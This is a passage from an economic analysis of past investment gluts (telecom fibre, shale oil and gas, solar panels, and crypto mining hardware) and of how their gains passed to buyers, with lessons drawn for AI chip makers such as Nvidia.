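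The size of the discount is harder to estimate. The jump in the value of ST Telemedia's stake suggests a bargain, but a dealer told GlobalCapital that the whole market was rising at the time. WilTel kept losing money even with little debt, so it was not obviously worth much more to a healthy rival. Leucadia's gain on the sale was also modest for a purchase made close to the bottom of the market. The low price was probably due partly to the fire sale and partly to cheap bandwidth.

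### Why the fibre stayed useful

Glass is only a small part of the cost of a fibre route. Carriers spend much more on rights of way and digging (Laser Focus World, *An unsolved mystery*), so it makes sense to put far more strands in each cable than anybody needs, up to 432, and to leave empty ducts in the trench for later cables. WilTel averaged 123 strands per cable on the routes it built itself. Engineers specify fibre to last 25 or 30 years, according to Richard Mack of the research firm KMI (quoted in Hardy 2002, *Is too much fiber not enough?*).

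The lasers, amplifiers and other electronics that light a strand are expensive, but a carrier can add them in stages. A technique called wavelength-division multiplexing sends many colours of light down one strand, each carrying its own data. By 2004 a strand could carry 96 or more channels of about 10 gigabits per second. US internet backbone traffic averaged roughly 300 gigabits per second in late 2002, which is less than half of what one strand with 80 such channels could handle. (No single strand could have done the job, since the traffic goes to different places.)

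These advances kept old fibre useful but also prolonged the glut. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the mileage of long-distance fibre in the United States grew about fivefold, and the amount that one strand could carry grew about a hundredfold. Together these raised potential capacity around 500 times, while demand rose about four times. A carrier that needed more capacity could add another wavelength of light to a strand already in use, so it had little reason to light another strand or buy one from a bankrupt carrier.

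This is why dark strands were so cheap in 2005. Young reports an average price of $350 to $400 a mile, with some routes going for $35. At the average price, a 3,000-mile strand across the country would have cost a little over $1 million. Equipping it would have cost millions more, and running it another $45,000 to $50,000 a month.

### What the dark-fibre figures measure

Writers on the telecom bust often repeat that only 2.7% of US fibre was in use in 2002, or that 85 to 95% of it was dark. Published estimates differ mainly because they are percentages of different totals. TeleGeography, a telecom research firm, estimated in about 2003 that carriers had lit 10% of strands and 10% of the possible channels on those strands, or 1% of potential capacity. If traffic filled 15% of the lit channels on average, only 0.15% of potential capacity was carrying data.

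| Share | Year | Share of what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% in use | 2001 | Lit capacity in US networks, on average | Hardy |
| 35% lit | 2001 | Strands in US carriers' networks | Hardy |
| 2.7% in use | 2002 | "Installed fiber", but probably potential capacity | Dreazen |
| 11% lit | 2004 | Cables between major US and European cities | Wired |
| 15% lit | 2005 | Strands in the United States | Young |
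| Under 5% in use | 2005 | Potential capacity of all US strands | Young |

Dreazen credits the 2.7% to TeleGeography. The firm's own announcements from those years reported the share of potential capacity that carriers had lit. Karnaugh copied one of them to a South African internet forum in *How far behind are we?*. It put the share at 3% for intercity routes in Europe and the United States, and at 2.8% for New York. The 2.7% is therefore very likely a share of potential capacity too, and does not mean that 97 of every 100 strands were dark.

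The 95% figure was circulating by June 2001, when Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* stated, without giving a source, that 5% of fibre in the ground was active. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Optical Fiber in Search of Users* credits the figure to the New York Times. The 85% is the 2005 estimate in the table. The popular range seems to combine the two, though they are four years apart and only one of them is attributed even to "researchers". The best-supported estimate of the share of strands that were dark is 85 to 90%, for 2004 and 2005.

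Such numbers make the waste look larger than it was, because a network needs spare capacity for its busiest moments. Merrill Lynch, the bank behind the 2001 estimates, considered average use of 15% historically normal and estimated the 2002 average at 10.7%. OFS, formerly Lucent's fibre business, assumed that peak use was ten times that average and predicted a shortage by the following winter. OFS made fibre, so it had an obvious interest in predicting a shortage. The shortage never came, as the price falls of 2004 show.

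### Was the boom's fibre ever used?

Carriers were putting idle fibre into use by April 2006, mainly to meet demand for home broadband, according to Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* (2006). Streaming video is usually said to have filled much of the rest by the early 2010s.

Odlyzko doubts this. His impression from talking to people in the industry is that much of the fibre laid around 2000 was never lit, because better fibre came on the market. Carriers had commonly buried four ducts and filled one, and at least some later ran the new fibre through the empty ducts. He asked other engineers for data from even one large carrier, but none supplied any. One replied that the vast majority of long-distance fibre was of a standard type that should still work. According to an article in Communications of the ACM about a decade after the bust, much of the old capacity remained unlit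 and nobody had a clear idea how much.

The most specific estimate is also weak. *Epistrophy Week Ahead* (2025), an investment newsletter from Epistrophy Capital Research, estimates that 42% of America's dark fibre can't serve links between AI data centres. The worst is a 1990s design that is nearly useless for modern equipment because different colours of light interfere with one another in it. But the 42% counts all of the older standard fibre as unusable, while the newsletter's own table counts only about half of that type and adds up to 34%.

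Recent building fits Odlyzko's account better than the usual one. Lumen, which now owns the networks of Level 3, WilTel and Qwest, plans to add 34 million miles of intercity fibre strands by the end of 2028, more than tripling what it has. Telecom Ramblings' *Lumen Targets AI Fiber Demand With New Build Plans* (2025) reports that Lumen is pulling some of the new fibre through spare duct from the dot-com boom, when Level 3 buried as many as a dozen ducts on some routes. Lumen would be unlikely to buy so much new fibre if the old strands were adequate. The old trenches and ducts, which were the expensive part, are certainly being used.

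### How the gain was divided

The later owners bought the networks cheaply, but few of them profited easily. Level 3 was still spending more cash than it took in in 2005, four years after the crash, and many experts doubted that it or Global Crossing could ever have a sound business. The buyers who did well bought near the bottom of the market, including ST Telemedia, whose gains were on paper, and Leucadia, which realised its gains. Because so many networks competed on the same routes, most of the benefit of a low purchase price went to customers.

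Customers that bought bandwidth in bulk had the most to gain. Long-distance prices fell by more than 90% in four years, according to a TeleGeography estimate in Wired. The cable company Comcast assembled a national fibre network to reduce its dependence on satellites, and the University of Minnesota and three others planned to buy their own link to Chicago. YouTube opened in 2005 and Netflix began streaming in 2007, and both would have been far more expensive to run at 2000 prices. It is unclear how much of their success was due to cheap fibre, since they also needed cheap servers and millions of homes with broadband.

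Households benefited less directly, because long-distance transmission was a small part of the cost of getting online. In about 2002, carrying all US internet backbone traffic would have cost about $2 billion a year at market prices, while American businesses and other organisations were paying about $15 billion for their internet connections. Free long-distance transmission would therefore have cut their bills by only about an eighth. Most of the money went on the local part of the network, the "last mile", where far fewer companies competed. Internet providers passed on some of their savings, according to TeleGeography's Stephan Beckert, and by 2004 many people could get broadband for a few dollars more than dial-up.

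Cheap bandwidth also held back some local fibre construction. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) reports that running fibre a few hundred feet from the street into a building could cost $200,000. The price of high-speed connections had fallen by nearly two-thirds in three years, which made it harder for telecom companies to earn that money back.

*The Broadband Bonus* (2009), by the economists Shane Greenstein and Ryan McDevitt, estimates that households' switch from dial-up to broadband created $8.3 to $10.6 billion of additional revenue for the companies selling access between 1999 and 2006. It puts consumer surplus, the difference between what users would have paid and what they did pay, at $4.8 to $6.7 billion. In a later paper, Greenstein and McDevitt found that broadband prices fell only modestly between 2004 and 2009, even after allowing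 for faster connections. Because revenue is not profit, these estimates don't show exactly how the gains were split. Still, the cable and telephone companies that owned the final connections to homes seem to have kept a good part of the benefit, while the price of long-distance bandwidth was collapsing.

Greenstein and McDevitt measured broadband as a whole, and cheap long-distance fibre was only one of the things that made broadband possible. Their estimate also leaves out what people gained from free services such as online video, which is probably how the fibre helped households most.

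## Shale and solar: how the bond-financed building of the 2010s passed its gains to buyers

Optical fibre can lie in the ground for decades until somebody needs it, but a shale oil well produces most of its oil in about two years, and a solar-panel factory can be out of date in five. Around 2010, American oil and gas companies borrowed heavily to drill shale wells, and solar companies, many of them Chinese, did the same to build panel factories. Bonds paid for much of the drilling, while the panel makers also relied on bank loans. Prices in both industries then fell by more than half while output held up or grew, and much of what lenders and shareholders lost went to buyers of the fuel and panels.

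### Drilling to stand still

Shale is a dense rock through which oil and gas barely flow. Drillers had known for half a century how to turn a well sideways through it and how to crack the rock by pumping in water and sand at high pressure (fracking), but combining the two became cheap enough for large-scale use only in the 2000s.

Output from a shale well starts high and falls quickly. According to the American Petroleum Institute's *Continued investment is needed to maintain or grow Permian production*, output from a typical new well in the Midland part of the Permian Basin in Texas falls from about 730 barrels a day to about 200 within a year, and the well yields some 80% of its lifetime total in its first two years. The institute lobbies for the industry and was arguing for more investment, but JPT, the journal of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, also reports a steep decline, of more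 than 50% in the first year and another 30% in the second.

Suppose a company drills ten wells, each of which produces 100 units in its first year and 40 in its second. The company produces 1,000 units in the first year, but without new wells it would produce only 400 in the second. It would have to spend 60% of its original drilling budget on six more wells just to keep output level, and it would need nine to increase output by 30%.

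Oil producers across the US now have to keep drilling new wells to sustain output. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Rapid declines from horizontal wells require more drilling to sustain production* (2025), wells in the 48 contiguous states produced 11.0 million barrels a day in December 2023, but the same wells produced 6.7 million a year later. Companies brought more than 15,000 new wells into production during 2024, and total output barely rose.

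A company trying to grow quickly under these conditions will usually spend more than it earns. *Oil and debt*, a 2015 article from the Bank for International Settlements, found that capital spending at the smaller US producers, many of them shale companies, exceeded their cash flow by a wide margin. On average, their debt had almost doubled as a share of their assets, while the ratio at the large US companies had hardly changed. Worldwide, oil and gas companies' outstanding bonds rose from $455 billion in 2006 to $1.4 trillion in 2014, although state-owned companies in countries such as Brazil, Russia and China accounted for a substantial part of that.

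Interest rates were very low, and lenders accepted oil still in the ground as collateral. A fall in the oil price reduces both the value of that collateral and the income that borrowers use to pay interest.

### After the price fell

Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell from $112 a barrel in June 2014 to $62 that December (Breul, *Crude oil prices down sharply in fourth quarter of 2014*, 2015). The American benchmark dropped below $27 in January 2016, its lowest in 13 years (Canada's National Energy Board, *2016 Review*, 2017). Brent averaged $44 in 2016 (EIA, *Crude oil prices increased in 2016, still below 2015 averages*, 2017). Shale was only part of the reason for the fall, since OPEC decided in November 2014 not to cut production and growth in Asia and Europe was slowing.

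EIA's *Oil and natural gas production jobs in May were 26% lower* (2016) reports that the number of working rigs fell 78%, from nearly 1,800 in the autumn of 2014 to a low of 404 in May 2016. Crude output that month was only 2% lower than in October 2014.

At first sight, these figures don't fit the investment accelerator, which explained the collapse of the telecom suppliers. Under the accelerator, orders fall much less when equipment wears out quickly, because replacement continues. US output grew by 16% in 2014. If existing wells were losing a third of their output each year, drillers had to add about 49 barrels of new capacity for every 100 they had. Keeping output level would still have taken 33, so drilling should have dropped by a third.

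Productivity explains most of the rest. In the main shale regions, each rig added more than twice as much new oil in early 2016 as in 2013, partly because of better technique and probably also because companies drilled only their best sites. If each rig adds twice as much oil, adding 33 barrels takes as many rigs as adding 16.5 used to, and the rig count falls by two thirds. Producers also let onshore output slip a little while offshore output in the Gulf of Mexico grew. So quick wear does not guarantee a supplier steady replacement sales, because customers can replace all the capacity they lose with much less equipment if the new equipment is far more productive than the old.

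The producers' lenders fared badly. The law firm Haynes Boone (2022), which counted North American bankruptcies, recorded the worst year for producers in 2016, with 70 filings and $56.8 billion of debt. Rigzone's *Oil, Gas Bankruptcy Filings Climb in 2019* gives a total of 208 producers with about $121.7 billion of debt by the end of 2019. *5 U.S. Oil Patch Firms See Bankruptcy Fears Turn Into Merger Mania*, an Investing.com article, puts the total at 274 producers by the end of 2021. The pandemic contributed to the later filings.

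Moody's, the credit-rating agency, studied 15 producers that filed for bankruptcy in 2015. Energy Voice reports that their creditors recovered an average of 21% of what they had lent, against about 59% in past decades. Holders of high-yield bonds, which are riskier and pay more interest, recovered 6%, against a usual 30%. Moody's thought this was at least as bad as the telecom collapse. The extreme case was Samson Resources, controlled by the private-equity firm KKR. *Worst Junk-Bond Bet Wipes Out Junior Lenders of KKR's Samson* (2015), from the American Bankruptcy Institute, reports that Samson's $2.25 billion of unsecured notes fell to half a cent on the dollar.

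Fire sales probably contributed, since the natural buyers of a bankrupt producer's wells were other producers short of cash. But wells, unlike fibre, keep emptying during bankruptcy negotiations, which weakens them as collateral. If the price recovers in three years, most of the oil will already have been sold at the low price.

Drilling rights last longer than wells, so creditors who took over companies with good rights could do well. CNN's *30% of shale oil companies could go belly up* (2020) named Chesapeake Energy, a pioneer of fracking, as a likely failure. Chesapeake filed for bankruptcy that June and emerged in February 2021 with its lenders as the main owners. Its new shares more than doubled in the next year and a half as gas prices rose. There were few such bargains. The consultancy Deloitte, whose study CNN was reporting, considered only 27% of the major producers attractive to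 buy. It also found that the shale industry had spent $300 billion more than it took in since 2010. According to JPT, the same companies wrote off $450 billion.

### Rigs, sand and service companies

Oil companies own few rigs. They hire them by the day from drilling contractors, who buy them from manufacturers, and they pay service companies to do the fracking. National Oilwell Varco, the largest maker of rig equipment, was so dominant that people in the industry joked that its initials stood for "No Other Vendor". Its revenue fell by about two-thirds, as steep a fall as Nortel's, from $21.4 billion in 2014 to $7.25 billion in 2016, when it reported a net loss of $2.41 billion.

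The company's sales fell more in divisions further removed from oil production. In the last quarter of 2016, according to the trade publication MDM, sales of new rig systems were 58% lower than a year earlier, and sales of spare parts and service for rigs were 40% lower. Sales in the division that makes drill bits and pipe, which drillers use up in every well, were down 30%. With three quarters of the rigs idle, contractors had no reason to order new ones and could take spare parts from the idle ones.

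How the contractors fared depended largely on their debts. Helmerich & Payne, which had little debt, lost more than half its revenue between 2014 and 2016 but kept paying its dividend. Chesapeake spun off its drilling and fracking business as Seventy Seven Energy in June 2014, the month the oil price peaked, and loaded it with debt. Seventy Seven was bankrupt two years later.

Haynes Boone's *Oilfield Services Bankruptcy Tracker* (2022) lists 293 bankruptcies of service companies and contractors between 2015 and 2021, with $121.9 billion of debt. This count includes some companies twice, since six of the 36 that filed in 2021, including the offshore driller Seadrill, were filing for a second time. Adding producers and pipeline companies brings the total to more than 600 cases and over $321 billion of debt.

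Revenue at Halliburton, one of the three largest service companies, fell from $32.9 billion in 2014 to $15.9 billion in 2016. Market Realist's *Analyzing Weatherford International's Growth Drivers in 4Q16* (2017) puts Halliburton's 2016 net loss at $5.7 billion. That overstates the damage from the slump, because $3.5 billion of it was the fee Halliburton paid its rival Baker Hughes after their merger fell through. Halliburton was large and creditworthy enough to wait for drilling to recover.

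Weatherford, a smaller competitor, did not. It had grown through acquisitions on borrowed money, and in 2016 it paid $140 million to settle the SEC's charges that it had inflated its earnings. It filed for bankruptcy on 1 July 2019. Under the deal described in Akin Gump's *Weatherford*, a law firm's account of the case, the holders of about $7.3 billion of notes would cancel them in return for 99% of the shares and some new notes, and the old shareholders would keep 1%. The day before the filing, the shares held by outside investors had a market value of about $50 million, according to Weatherford's annual report for 2019. The company left bankruptcy that December with $6.2 billion less debt, according to JPT's *Weatherford Emerges from Chapter 11, Eliminates $6.2 Billion in Debt* (2019), and kept selling the same services in competition with other firms.

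Sand suppliers failed for a different reason. Fracking crews pump sand into the cracks in the rock to hold them open, and after 2014 they used more and more of it per well, so demand had passed its old peak by 2017. Most of the sand came by rail from Wisconsin. Then several companies opened mines in West Texas, close to the wells, which saved buyers the cost of rail freight. The price fell and the northern mines lost their customers. Emerge Energy Services went bankrupt in 2019, and Covia and Hi-Crush did in 2020, even though Hi-Crush had opened one of the first Texas mines.

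### The split of the gains from shale gas

Gas buyers did much better than gas producers. Hausman and Kellogg (2015), in *Welfare and Distributional Implications of Shale Gas*, estimated how each fared between 2007 and 2013, when US gas production rose by a quarter. They had to work out what gas would have cost in 2013 without the shale boom, because a recession and a shift in demand had also affected the actual price.

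They therefore used the weather to estimate how strongly drilling and consumption respond to price. A cold winter drains the country's gas stores and raises the price for months afterwards. Cold weather in other states last winter affects how much gas a household in Ohio uses this summer only through the price. With 2013's demand and 2007's supply, the estimated price was $7.33 per thousand cubic feet. With 2013's supply it was $3.88, so the boom had cut the price by $3.45.

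Buyers' gain is calculated from that price cut and the amount they bought. For producers, old and new wells have to be counted separately, because an existing well costs almost nothing to run and its owner gets no benefit from new drilling technology. Hausman and Kellogg assumed that output from wells drilled in 2007 or earlier had shrunk by 11.1% a year, which leaves 717 billion cubic feet a month in 2013. Selling that much gas for $3.45 less per thousand cubic feet costs the owners about $30 billion a year. Owners of newer wells gained because fracking let them sell far more gas, although at a lower price.

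| Group | Change, billions of dollars a year | Range under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of gas | +74 | +45 to +93 |
| Owners of wells drilled by 2007 | −30 | |
| Owners of newer wells | +4 | |
| All producers | −26 | −40 to −8 |
| Buyers and producers together | +48 | +37 to +56 |

The $30 billion is a transfer from the owners of old wells to buyers. Most of these owners had taken no part in the shale boom. Producers in Texas, which had many conventional wells, were $8.3 billion a year worse off, while producers in Pennsylvania, where output had been small before shale, were $5.4 billion better off. Some of the producers' gains also went to landowners, whose royalties averaged between 13% and 21% in the main shale regions, and to rig owners while rigs were scarce.

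Among the buyers, power stations gained about $25 billion a year, industry $22 billion, households $17 billion, and shops and offices $11 billion. Gas distributors passed the whole fall in the wholesale price on to retail customers, as one would expect because their prices are regulated. Fertiliser makers did not pass their savings on, because they compete with producers who don't get the same cheap gas and sell at world prices that American gas hardly affects.

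The estimate may be too optimistic for two reasons. It leaves out environmental damage, and Hausman and Kellogg put the greenhouse-gas cost alone at $3 billion to $28 billion in 2013. It also infers the cost of new wells from how many wells companies drilled at each price. If cheap credit led companies to drill wells that never repaid their cost, this method counts them as low-cost wells and overstates what producers gained. Deloitte's finding of $300 billion in overspending mainly concerns oil, but it makes such drilling likely, and in that case producers and their lenders lost more than $26 billion a year.

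### Silicon, panels and two bankruptcies

Solar prices fell further than oil and gas prices and did not recover. Most panels use cells made from polysilicon, a highly purified form of silicon. When Germany began paying generous fixed prices for solar power in the 2000s, demand for polysilicon exceeded what the few chemical plants that made it could supply, and the spot price rose above $400 a kilogram in 2008, roughly ten times the cost of production. Dozens of companies built new plants, many of them in China. By the end of 2012 the spot price was about $16, and most of China's smaller producers had stopped operating because that price did not cover even their running costs.

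Solar panel prices also fell, from about $4 per watt of capacity in 2008 to around 80 cents in 2012. By then the world's factories could make about twice as many panels as customers were installing, even though annual installations had grown from 6–7 gigawatts to about 30. Buyers benefited while manufacturers suffered, much as internet users gained from the telecom bust after 2000.

Suntech, based in Wuxi, China, was the world's largest panel maker in 2011. During the shortage it had agreed to buy silicon wafers for ten years from the American supplier MEMC, and in 2011 it paid about $120 million to escape the contract. It had also borrowed from Chinese state banks and sold foreign investors convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares. On 15 March 2013 it failed to repay $541 million of these bonds, the first default by a mainland Chinese company on bonds it had sold overseas.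 Like Nortel, Suntech was partly to blame for its own troubles. In 2012 it disclosed that €560 million of German government bonds backing one of its guarantees might never have existed.

Suntech's main factory kept running. Shunfeng, another Chinese company, bought the Wuxi business for 3 billion yuan, nearly $500 million, which was about a third of what the business owed. The creditors of that business, mainly Chinese banks, had first claim on the money, while foreign bondholders had lent to the parent company, which owned little else. Like the telecom carriers that came out of Chapter 11, the new owner could undercut rivals that were still paying their debts.

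MEMC moved into building solar farms and renamed itself after a developer it had bought, SunEdison. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2016 with $16.1 billion of liabilities. SunEdison failed because it bought wind and solar projects faster than their income could support the debt, and relied on selling finished projects to two listed companies it controlled, whose shares collapsed in 2015. The panel glut is often blamed, but a developer gains from cheap panels. The projects had long-term contracts for their electricity, and the solar farms kept earning money after Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, took control of both listed companies in 2017.

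Investors funded only part of the buyers' gain. Electricity customers in Germany and elsewhere paid for solar subsidies through their bills, and while panel prices were falling faster than governments could cut the subsidised rates, owners of new solar roofs kept the difference. The United States and the European Union also put import duties on Chinese panels from 2012 and 2013, so their own buyers got less of the fall in prices. Chinese banks had lent to factories that could not repay them, and so in effect subsidised customers all over the world.

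### The companies that sold the factories

Applied Materials, an American maker of machines for chip factories, tried to build a similar business in solar. From 2007 it sold complete production lines, called SunFab, that coated 5.7-square-metre glass sheets with a very thin film of silicon. Thin-film panels converted less sunlight into electricity than ordinary panels, but they needed only about a hundredth of the silicon, a great advantage when silicon cost $400 a kilogram.

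By 2010 silicon was far cheaper and the advantage had gone. That July, Applied Materials stopped selling SunFab lines to new customers and took a charge of about $400 million. Its customers fared worse because the factories they had bought could make only one kind of panel, and several of these companies soon failed.

Applied Materials also sold machines for making ordinary panels, and that business boomed for another year. Sales in its solar division reached $2.0 billion in fiscal 2011, then fell to $0.4 billion and $0.2 billion over the next two years. Meyer Burger, a Swiss company that made saws for cutting silicon into wafers, had a similar rise and fall in sales.

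| Supplier | Sales at the peak | Sales after the fall | Change | What happened to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Oilwell Varco | $21.4 billion (2014) | $7.25 billion (2016) | −66% | US crude output down 2% |
| Halliburton | $32.9 billion (2014) | $15.9 billion (2016) | −52% | US crude output down 2% |
| Applied Materials, solar division | $2.0 billion (2011) | $0.17 billion (2013) | −91% | World solar installations up about 25% |
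| Meyer Burger | 1.3 billion francs (2011) | 0.2 billion francs (2013) | −85% | World solar installations up about 25% |

The output figure covers only the United States from October 2014 to May 2016, while both oil suppliers also sold abroad. Even so, the solar suppliers fell further than any of the telecom suppliers, although customers were installing more panels every year. Panel makers had built enough factories for several years of growth and had no money to build more.

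Equipment makers had also helped to create the glut. A newcomer in 2008 could buy the machines for making solar cells, and often the training to use them, from suppliers such as Applied Materials and the German company Centrotherm. Within a year or two, it could make panels as good as those of the established German and Japanese companies. Each sale to a newcomer earned the supplier revenue but also gave its existing customers another competitor.

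### Why buyers collected the gains

Buyers of oil, gas and solar panels do not care who produced them, so a seller who charges even slightly more than the market price sells nothing. The price therefore depends on the costs of the highest-cost producer whose output buyers still need.

Suppose a factory spends 60 on silicon, glass, wages and power for each solar panel and needs another 20 per panel to repay the cost of building it. At a price of 80 the owner breaks even. At 65 the factory keeps running because each panel still brings in 5 more than it costs to make, but the lenders will not be fully repaid. Now a rival opens a newer factory that spends 40 per panel and needs 15 to repay its construction. If enough others copy it, the price settles at 55. That is below the first factory's running costs, so it closes even though its machines still work. Buyers pay 25 less than when the price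 was 80, and they get the whole saving because the new owners earn only a normal return.

How long a glut lasts depends on the gap between running cost and full cost. Solar panel factories spend most of their money on materials, so they close when the price falls a little below full cost. Nearly all of an oil well's costs come before it produces any oil, so owners rarely idle one. Output then falls only as wells run dry, which takes a year or two in shale and much longer in conventional fields.

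Debt may prolong a glut further. *Oil and debt* argues that when the price falls, a producer with interest to pay will pump as much as it can and sell future output in advance to protect its income, which pushes the price down again. Its evidence is that producers' sales of oil futures rose as prices fell after the middle of 2014, though it calls for more investigation. Owners keep wells running whether or not they have debts, so borrowing probably mattered more before the slump, when it paid for wells that companies could not have drilled out of their own income.

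How far the price has to fall depends on how much more customers buy when it does. Hausman and Kellogg estimate that, in the long run, a 1% lower gas price raises use by about 0.4%. At that rate, customers will take 10% more gas only if the price falls by about 21%. Solar buyers, helped by subsidies, responded far more strongly, but the number of factories grew even faster, and did so again ten years later. By 2024 the world could make about twice as many panels as it was installing, and Longi, one of the largest Chinese producers, lost 8.6 billion yuan that year.

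### What carries over to AI chips

An owner of AI chips resembles a shale producer more than a fibre carrier. Chips stay useful for only a few years, so the owner must keep buying new ones and has little time to repay loans. Some newer cloud companies, like the smaller shale producers, have borrowed to grow faster than their income allows, and a slump that cuts their rental income also cuts the value of their collateral. Chips of a given model are also nearly interchangeable. A customer who rents an Nvidia chip by the hour can rent the same chip from a dozen other companies, so in a glut rents could fall towards the cost of power and cooling, much as gas prices fell for debt-free owners of old wells.

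For Nvidia, the shale rig count is the more worrying precedent. Replacement orders ought to support its sales sooner than they supported the fibre makers', but each new generation of chips does much more work than the last. Customers who wanted only to maintain their capacity could therefore replace their retired chips with far fewer new ones.

Neither boom had a supplier like Nvidia, which keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. National Oilwell Varco dominated its market but kept less than 30 cents. The solar equipment makers had competitors for nearly every machine, and panel makers had almost no margin. Nvidia's margin gives it a large part of the gain when it sells a chip, before anyone knows whether the buyer will earn back the price. The margin also leaves room for a deep price cut. If a chip that costs 25 to make sold for 50 instead of 100, Nvidia would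 still keep half of the price. Solar prices followed costs down because dozens of companies were competing to survive. Nvidia alone could decide how quickly new AI chips become cheaper, subject to competition from AMD and from the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Each price cut would lower the value of the chips its customers already own.

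## Mining chips: when used hardware competes with new

Nvidia's customers can also hurt Nvidia by selling old chips to people who would otherwise have bought new ones. In 2018 and again in 2022, cryptocurrency miners stopped buying Nvidia's graphics cards, and many put the cards they owned up for sale. Other miners used chips that could only mine Bitcoin, so they could sell them only to other miners.

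Mining is how some cryptocurrencies record payments. Computers race to solve an arithmetic puzzle, and the winner of each round adds a batch of transactions to the public record and receives new coins. The Bitcoin network adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle so that it pays out coins at about the same rate however many machines take part. A machine's income is therefore

daily income = coins paid out per day × price of a coin × (the machine's speed ÷ the speed of all machines together)

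Doubling the number of mining machines halves what each one earns, because the total number of coins produced stays the same. The machines therefore never run short of work as a fibre network can, but their earnings can fall below the cost of their electricity.

### Chips with only one use

Bitcoin miners use ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), which perform one calculation far more efficiently than graphics cards but can do nothing else. A buyer therefore pays only for the income the chip will bring in above its electricity bill.

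Duan (2018), in *Shenzhen's Bitcoin-Mining Hardware Sellers Struggle as Bitcoin Price Falls*, describes how directly the prices of mining machines followed the income from mining. In January 2018 Bitmain, a Chinese company with over 70% of the market for mining machines, released the A3 at 20,800 yuan, and within ten days dealers were asking 45,000. Even at 40,000 yuan, the machine would have paid for itself in under 20 days. Bitmain then took orders for a second batch with the same components at a third of the original price, for delivery in March. Buyers thought this reasonable because more machines would be sharing the same coins by then.

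The price of Bitcoin fell about 44% in November 2018, from about $6,400 to about $3,600. For a machine earning $5 a day and using $2 of electricity, a fall of that size would have reduced earnings to $2.80 and cut the owner's margin by 73%, from $3 to 80 cents. A less efficient machine that used $3 of electricity would have gone from making $2 a day to losing 20 cents, and its owner would have done better to switch it off.

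F2Pool, a large group of miners who share their earnings, said that at least 600,000 machines had shut down since the middle of the month, according to the South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining rigs on sale at steep discounts as cryptocurrencies crash*. Four models no longer earned enough to cover their electricity at 6 US cents per kilowatt-hour. One was Bitmain's Antminer S9, which dealers had sold for 34,000 yuan, more than $5,000, a year earlier. Canaan, the second-largest maker, cut the price of all its new machines to $200. Its most powerful model had sold for $742.

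Miners with cheap electricity are the natural buyers of old machines, which can still be worth running at their power prices. But the fall in the coin price cuts their income too. The bankrupt fibre carriers faced the same fire-sale problem, but mining machines have no buyers at all outside the industry.

Bitcoin ASICs also lose value in good times, because newer ones do the same calculation with less electricity. *Depreciation* (2025), a post on DSHR's Blog by the early Nvidia engineer David Rosenthal, cites an estimate that their economic life is about 16 months. Mining companies commonly spread the cost over five years in their accounts.

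Bitmain made the same mistake as Lucent. It expected the boom to continue and placed large orders with its chip manufacturers in early 2018, but then its own sales slowed. It wrote down its inventory by $391 million in the first half of the year. BitMEX Research calculates in *Unboxing Bitmain's IPO (Part 2)* (2018) that sales fell from $1.9 billion in the first quarter to $0.9 billion in the second, when Bitmain lost $395 million. The loss is approximate because BitMEX Research worked out the second-quarter figures by subtracting leaked first-quarter figures from those in the prospectus. It also thinks some of the write-downs were for failed chip designs, which would have cost money even in a boom.

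The third quarter was probably worse. Cryptonewz (2019) reports, from an unnamed source, that Bitmain made a profit of around $500 million in the first nine months on slightly over $3 billion of revenue. Revenue through June was $2.8 billion, which leaves $0.2 to $0.3 billion for the third quarter, a fall of more than 80% in six months. Ciena's sales took two years to fall that far. If the nine-month profit is right, Bitmain lost about $240 million in the third quarter, since the prospectus gives a first-half net profit of $742 million. Cryptonewz puts the loss at roughly $500 million because it uses a first-half profit of $1 billion.

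Bitmain also held cryptocurrency worth $887 million in mid-2018, so its savings fell in value along with its customers' income. In March 2019 it let its application to list in Hong Kong lapse, according to The Star's *Crypto mining giant Bitmain lets Hong Kong IPO application lapse* (2019). Its dominant market share had given it power over prices, but this helped little once customers could not earn back even a low price.

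### Cards that gamers would buy

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used a puzzle that needed a lot of fast memory, which graphics cards have. The price of its coin, ether, rose from under $10 at the start of 2017 to nearly $800 a year later. Miners bought the same cards as gamers, from the same shops.

Nvidia could not tell gamers and miners apart in its sales. The SEC's *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022) found that Nvidia's gaming revenue rose 52% and 25%, compared with a year earlier, in two successive quarters of 2017. Sales staff, particularly in China, reported that miners were behind much of the demand, and the company's own estimates also suggested this. Nvidia disclosed its sales of special mining processors, which gave investors the impression that mining had not much affected gaming revenue. In May 2022 it paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying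 the findings.

The penalty was small, but the missing information mattered to investors, who wanted to know how much of Nvidia's growth would last. Mining demand could disappear if coin prices fell. An analyst at RBC Capital Markets later estimated that mining had brought Nvidia $1.95 billion between the spring of 2017 and the summer of 2018, while the company had reported about $600 million.

The price of ether fell through 2018 and miners stopped buying graphics cards. Nvidia sells mostly to card makers and distributors, which had stocked up on mid-range cards. On 28 January 2019 Nvidia cut its revenue forecast for the quarter then ending from $2.7 billion to $2.2 billion (Nvidia, 2019), and its shares fell 15% in early trading (Morris, 2019). When Nvidia published its results, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, blamed "post-crypto excess channel inventory" and weaker demand generally.

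Mining does not account for the whole fall. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2019 Results* shows gaming revenue down $785 million from a year earlier, but more than $200 million of that probably came from lower sales of chips for games consoles. Morris adds that Nvidia's new high-end cards sold poorly and that demand in China was weakening. Huang was also describing unsold new cards, though these reduce a maker's orders much as used ones do. JDS Uniphase had found the same when its customers ran down their stocks.

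Nvidia recovered quickly. A year later its quarterly revenue was up 41% to $3.11 billion, and its full-year revenue for fiscal 2020 was only 7% lower than the year before (Nvidia, 2020).

### The end of Ethereum mining

The second glut was larger. Prices of cryptocurrencies and graphics cards had soared during the pandemic, and Bloomberg estimated that miners bought 35% of consumer graphics cards in the run-up to the late-2021 peak (TechSpot's *Used graphics card prices fall up to 50%*). Ethereum's developers were preparing to end mining by switching to proof of stake, a system in which the people who check transactions put up coins as a deposit instead of racing to solve puzzles. Nvidia warned investors in May 2021 that the change could increase resales of its cards and reduce demand for new ones (The Block's *Nvidia*, 2021).

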